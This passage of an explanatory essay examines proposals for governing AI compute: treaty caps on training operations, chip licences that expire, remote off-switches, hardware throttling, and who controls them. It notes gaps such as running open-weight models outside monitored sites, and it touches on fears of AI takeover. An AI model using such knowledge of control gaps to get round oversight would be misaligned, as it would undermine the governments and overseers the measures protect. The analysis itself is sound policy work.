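The draft limits training runs by the number of operations they use. Runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and smaller runs would need no approval. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into declared data centres. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many.

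At full speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and would need about two years to reach 10²⁴, so a secret group of chips just below the size limit could not quickly train a forbidden model.

If inspectors found worrying abilities, the coalition's technical body could pause one training run or a whole class of them. No national law described earlier allows that. The draft also lets that body's head tighten some limits immediately for 30 days. After that, the change needs the Executive Council's approval. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto.

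The treaty is much weaker against a dangerous model that people are already using, since its limits apply to training. Sixteen H100s have a total of 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold two compressed copies of Amazon's open-weight Ergo, so a company could run Ergo outside the monitored sites without breaking the treaty. Scher and colleagues accept this. They think governments can prevent major retraining but can't stop people from using parameters that are already public. They also warn that controlling the use of models would require more invasive measures, which is one of their reasons for wanting to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model.

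Better methods would also weaken the limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after four years a legal run of 10²⁴ operations could produce what takes 81 times as much computation today. The treaty therefore restricts research too, which they admit is normally a bad idea.

They also admit that governments lacked the political will for it, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. In July 2026 the MIRI Technical Governance Team published a project on limiting the connections between chips to verify that the chips aren't training a model. If that worked, ordinary services could keep running with less intrusion from inspectors.

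### Chips that need a licence to run

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes building a switch into every high-performance data-centre chip. A security module on the chip checks for an up-to-date licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. If the licence expires, the chip stops working. The report proposes using this first to enforce export controls and later, possibly, international agreements on AI.

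*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that a licence that expires is the only reliable kind of remote off switch, because the owner controls which signals reach the chip and could block a stop signal. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a variant in which each chip has a budget of operations and needs a renewal once the budget runs out. This would suit a pause in training, because training uses up the budget quickly.

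The length of a licence determines how fast a halt works. If licences last 30 days and expire evenly, refusing to renew them stops only about 3% of chips a day. With daily licences, refusing renewal would stop every chip within 24 hours, but a fault at the licensing office lasting more than a day would also stop every chip it served, including those in hospitals.

Withholding a chip's licence stops it from running the dangerous model, but also the fallback and unrelated work such as weather forecasting. Licences are therefore better suited to enforcing an order than to carrying it out. An authority could order data centres to replace a dangerous model with a certified fallback, and withhold licences only from those that refused.

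*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes slowing chips down instead of stopping them. In simulations of an Nvidia chip, restricting parts of its memory system cut its performance on AI work by up to 80%, so a one-hour task could take five hours. The operator could accept the delay or switch to a weaker model to keep up the speed. Throttling might therefore push operators towards a fallback without cutting anyone off. It would hinder an agent that has to act quickly more than an attacker who needs only a few answers and can wait.

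None of this is ready to use. CNAS estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to make the security good enough, and getting enough of the new chips into service could take about four more years. Axios reported in September 2026 that existing versions still needed hardening. A chip licence would come much too late to prevent the takeover of the internet that Amodei feared could happen within a year.

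### Why chips are harder to replace than models

A router can offer models from many providers, but the hardware they run on comes from far fewer places. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and Barnett and colleagues estimate that there are dozens of highly advanced chip factories. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan are also important to the supply chain. CNAS therefore thinks a small number of allied countries could get the controls into all cutting-edge chips.

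Hosting is also concentrated, though less extremely, as the UK survey of financial firms' cloud use showed. A developer can download an open-weight model and offer it as a service within days, but a new chip factory is large, expensive and hard to hide.

This control doesn't cover chips already in use. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that the world's AI computing would grow tenfold in two years. If it does, a rule that covers only new chips would apply to 90% of the total by then. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share, and that the remaining 10% would equal all the AI computing that existed when the rule began. They want governments to track those chips down.

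Concentration also means everyone has to trust the same few suppliers. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that this concentration makes it harder to verify that a chip contains what it should, and that no single technique gives enough protection. Two governments sharing a switch would each want to be sure that the other hadn't altered it.

### Who holds the switch

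A shared switch can fail everywhere at once. If a chip-licensing office made a mistake like NYSE Arca's in 2015, it could stop thousands of unrelated services. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of small security blocks in each chip so that no single block is a weak point. This wouldn't protect against a bad decision by the people issuing licences.

Whoever controls the switch could also abuse it. The June order, which some observers suspected was a punishment, covered only two models. Control over chips would let an official threaten a company's entire business, or another country's. Barnett and Scher list protection against illegitimate power grabs and hacking among the questions that still need research.

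One answer is to require several governments to sign each licence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests requiring signatures from all of them or from a majority. If all must sign, any one government can shut the chips down by refusing, which makes abuse easier. Technical faults are also more likely to shut the chips down. Suppose five governments each run a signing system that works 99.9% of the time, their faults are unrelated, and chips need constant approval. Requiring all five signatures would leave the chips without approval for about 44 hours a year, while requiring three would reduce that to less than a second.

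A majority rule is better on both counts, though a majority could still use the switch against one country. A rule built into every chip, such as a limit on the size of training runs, is harder to use against one target because it applies to everyone. But it can't halt a single model that turns out to be dangerous in a way nobody foresaw.

MIRI's researchers concede that their plans would greatly expand governments' power and could help authoritarian governments. They would limit abuse through joint control, narrow powers and transparency. They also argue that the alternative is worse, because whoever first controlled a superhuman AI might gain unrivalled power. Scher and colleagues think this group could be as small as one to ten people. The argument is strong for readers who expect such an AI soon. Someone who mainly worries about phishing or faulty agents has better reason to prefer safe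 fallback models, because MIRI's plans would introduce a large new danger to deal with a smaller one.

### Countries that would rather build their own

A switch gives buyers a reason to look for chips without one. Anthropic's foreign customers learned in June that an American official could take away their model overnight, and a licence would extend that risk to the machines in their own data centres. CNAS already worried that broad export controls would lead to the "de-Americanization" of chip supply chains.

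CNAS (2024) argues that well-designed controls in chips could reduce that risk, because the government could restrict particular users instead of whole countries. This is persuasive for a buyer who couldn't otherwise get the chips. But a French or Indian company that can already buy them freely would gain nothing from the licence, and would have a new reason to fear that the government could restrict its use of them.

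The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that an agreement doesn't need every country, because a coalition that controls advanced chips, factories and cloud access could detect and deter most outsiders who tried to carry on. Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure if the existing chips and supply chain were gone.

China, by contrast, has data centres, engineers and some of the best open-weight models, so a switch held by the United States and its allies would probably stop working there long before it did anywhere else. If the United States and China held the switch jointly, everyone else would have few other suppliers. Under MIRI's draft, though, the two countries would have to let each other's inspectors into their largest data centres, a far bigger step than the incident hotline they have now.
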